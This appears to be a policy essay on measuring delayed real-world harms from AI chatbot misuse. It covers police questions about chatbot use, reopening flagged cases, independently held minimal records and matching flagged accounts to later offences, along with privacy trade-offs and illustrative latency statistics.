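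Asking the question would take little time. One extra minute on each of a million cases comes to about 16,700 hours, or what about ten people work in a year. Searching devices and requesting account data would take far longer, so a full answer may be realistic only for serious crimes.

The main objection is that police might search phones they would otherwise have left alone, just to fill in a box on a form. A government could limit the question to evidence that investigators already hold lawfully. Investigators would then miss more old conversations, but the separate box for "did not look" would at least show how often they had not checked. This seems the best of the four measures to start with, because it concerns people who are already under investigation.

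### Reopening old cases

A company could reopen a closed case about a flagged user when the user's name appears in a criminal investigation, when its own criteria change, or when a newer model makes an old answer more dangerous.

OpenAI has agreed to one such review, according to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports his statement on 5 March 2026 that Altman had promised to apply the company's new safety standards to previously flagged cases and check whether any should go to the police. OpenAI had not confirmed the promise when Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* appeared, and it is not known to have published any results since. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK.

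If OpenAI had rechecked its banned accounts as soon as it relaxed its referral criteria, some months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, it might have warned the police in time. This is uncertain because O'Leary's judgement that the company would now refer the attacker's account was based partly on what the company had learned since, and nobody knows what the police would have done.

OpenAI already has a procedure for adding to old reports of child sexual abuse material. It sends these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that forwards them to the police, and includes supplemental reports in its totals. A similar procedure for violence or weapons would let a company add later evidence to an earlier referral.

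Reviewing 100,000 closed cases at ten minutes each would take about ten staff-years. The company would also have to act before it deleted the text.

Users could reasonably object that the company was rereading their private conversations and judging them by standards adopted later. Most of these users would have done nothing wrong in the meantime. The company could promise to contact the police only if it had new evidence of danger, but it would then again miss slow plans by people who had stopped using the chatbot. A better compromise may be to reopen cases only after a specific event, such as a change in criteria or a police inquiry, and have a second reviewer confirm any referral.

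### Minimal records under independent custody

A company could delete the text of a flagged conversation on its usual schedule but have an independent body keep a short record for longer. The record might contain a code for the account, the dates, the model, the kind of help requested, whether the model gave it, and a digital fingerprint of the conversation. The independent body would release a record only if a court ordered it after serious harm. The company would keep the key that links the codes to accounts, so neither could identify a user without the other.

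NASA's role in aviation safety reporting is only a partial precedent, because NASA collects reports from people who choose to send them, while an AI custodian would hold records about people who had not agreed to be listed.

How much the longer period would help depends on the latency. The shares in this table are based on an assumed exponential distribution and cover only assistance that the company flagged.

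| Mean latency | Harms that occur within 2 years | Harms that occur within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 49% | 96% |
| 10 years | 18% | 63% |

Investigators already ask for other data more often than for conversations. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company received 224 government requests for non-content data in the second half of 2025, about three times the number for content. In the first half of 2026 it received 620, about four times the number for content. Courts and companies therefore have some experience with requests that exclude chat text.

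Short records take up little storage, so most of the money would go to the custodian's staff, security and legal work. A more serious problem is that an accused person could not properly answer a record without the conversation behind it. "Asked for help with explosives" might describe a terrorist, a novelist or a mining student. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objected to evidence that included only one side of a conversation, and a minimal record would include neither side.

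A court could allow investigators to use the record only to find other evidence. That would protect the accused but make the record less useful in old cases, where other evidence is most likely to have disappeared.

### Matching flagged accounts with later offences

A company could also compare the accounts it has flagged or banned with lists of people who later committed serious crimes. OpenAI did this for one person when it found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which its automated system for detecting banned users had missed. No company is known to compare all its flagged accounts with later offences.

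Suppose a company has flagged one million users, of whom 100 later cause serious harm. To find those 100, it compares users' names, ages and cities with those of known offenders. The comparison finds 80 of them, but it also selects 1% of the other 999,900 users because they share details with an offender. More than 99% of the 10,079 matches are therefore wrong, even though it correctly rejects 99% of the harmless users.

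| Share of harmless users the rule selects | Wrong matches | True matches | True cases among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 80 | 44% |

The numbers are invented, but the problem is the same as with police referrals. Checking each match by hand would take staff about 5,000 hours at half an hour per person, and they would be comparing criminal records with the accounts of nearly 10,000 harmless people.

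Unchecked matches would also be a poor basis for statistics. A researcher who knew the rule's error rates could subtract the expected number of wrong matches, but the actual number would typically vary by about 100 through chance alone, which is as large as the number of offenders being counted. If the true rate of wrong matches were 1.05% instead of 1%, there would be another 500 wrong matches, and the corrected estimate would rise from about 100 offenders to more than 700.

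Starting with the offence would be better. After a conviction for a serious attack, the police could send AI companies the email addresses and phone numbers found on the offender's devices. The companies would say whether they had an account with those details, whether they had flagged it, and when. Exact details would produce far fewer wrong matches than names and cities, and nobody would have to compare a million flagged users with criminal records.

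Researchers could still calculate a rate if each company published how many accounts it had flagged in each year. For example, they could divide the number of offenders flagged in 2027 by all the users flagged in 2027. They could use the companies' answers about unflagged accounts to make a comparison with other users. This method would miss offenders whom the police never catch and those who used false details, so the rate would be a minimum. It would also require some record of who had held a closed account.

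### Privacy objections and replies

All four measures would add to the private information that authorities can obtain. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's description of chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that people confide legal worries and health concerns to them. Both the police and opponents in a civil lawsuit can seek this information, so a record kept to solve terrorist attacks might later appear in a divorce case.

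A law could limit the records to serious violence and comparable crimes, bar their use in civil cases, and set a date for deleting them. These limits would address much of the objection if later governments kept them. Geist's concern about chatbot reporting also applies here, since a government that found the records useful might want the same for emails and text messages.

Lasting records could also change how people behave. Mitchell and colleagues warn that participants who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently. Someone with violent thoughts might stop asking for help, and a careful offender might switch to an open-weight model on his own computer. The records would then cover many harmless users and miss some of the most dangerous ones. This problem affects the standard question less, because investigators could also find traces of a private model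 on a suspect's computer.

Some privacy techniques work much better for frequent harms than for rare ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, which randomly alters each person's data before it is collected. Suppose each of a million yes-or-no records has a one in four chance of being reversed. Nobody can rely on any single record, but a researcher can still estimate the total, with a typical error of about 870. That error is small enough to study loneliness among 100,000 users but too large to count 100 attackers.

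Monitoring also raises the question of whom the company should serve. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people rely on over long periods owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that monitoring for harm across many users is one of the measures that follow from these duties. But developers owe these duties to users, and the victims of misuse are usually other people. On this view, a company that kept records to protect those victims would at least have to tell its users about them. Solomon said that OpenAI would include Canadian privacy experts in its process for reviewing high-risk cases. This might help with individual decisions, but it would not settle how long companies should keep records about harmless people.

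### Whether late findings can guide new models

A company that replaced its models every ten weeks, as Anthropic did with its 5.1 models, would release about 26 generations in five years. If researchers discovered in 2032 that a 2027 model had helped people commit serious crimes, the company would probably have withdrawn that model long before.

Findings about people and institutions should stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. Researchers might learn how long offenders wait before acting, whether flagged users commit more crimes than similar unflagged ones, or whether success in an uplift trial predicts real harm. Companies could use the answers to set retention periods and referral thresholds for models built after the study began.

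Drug regulation has made similar use of old evidence. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. As Gailmard and colleagues recount, Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling any new drug.

Gailmard and colleagues also want testers to use reports of harm when designing tests before release. If investigators found that several attackers had needed a chatbot's help to avoid detection, testers could examine new models for that ability. This would work even five years later, as long as attackers still faced the same obstacle. But if newer models had shortened preparation from three years to three months, latencies measured in 2027 would mislead anyone who applied them in 2032.

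Researchers could get the first results in less than five years. Suppose they follow a group of users who will eventually cause 100 harms, and the time from AI assistance to harm is exponentially distributed. The number of harms in the first two years would give them some information about how many are still to come.

| Mean latency | Harms in the first year | Harms in the second year | Second year compared with first |
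|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 | 23 | 37% |
| 3 years | 28 | 20 | 72% |
| 10 years | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A sharp fall in new cases in the second year would suggest that most of the harm comes quickly, while a small fall would suggest that much more is still to come. With so few cases, researchers could probably distinguish a mean delay of one year from a mean of three, but not three from ten. They would still have to assume the shape of the distribution's tail.

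OpenAI could publish such early results in its planned Community Safety Report. According to Rijo, OpenAI has promised that the report will cover how well its safeguards work. Each edition could update the outcomes for accounts flagged in earlier periods, as insurers update past years' claims in a run-off triangle. If the first edition gave the number of accounts flagged in each month it covered, researchers in 2032 could at least compare the harms that had surfaced by then with the number of accounts flagged.
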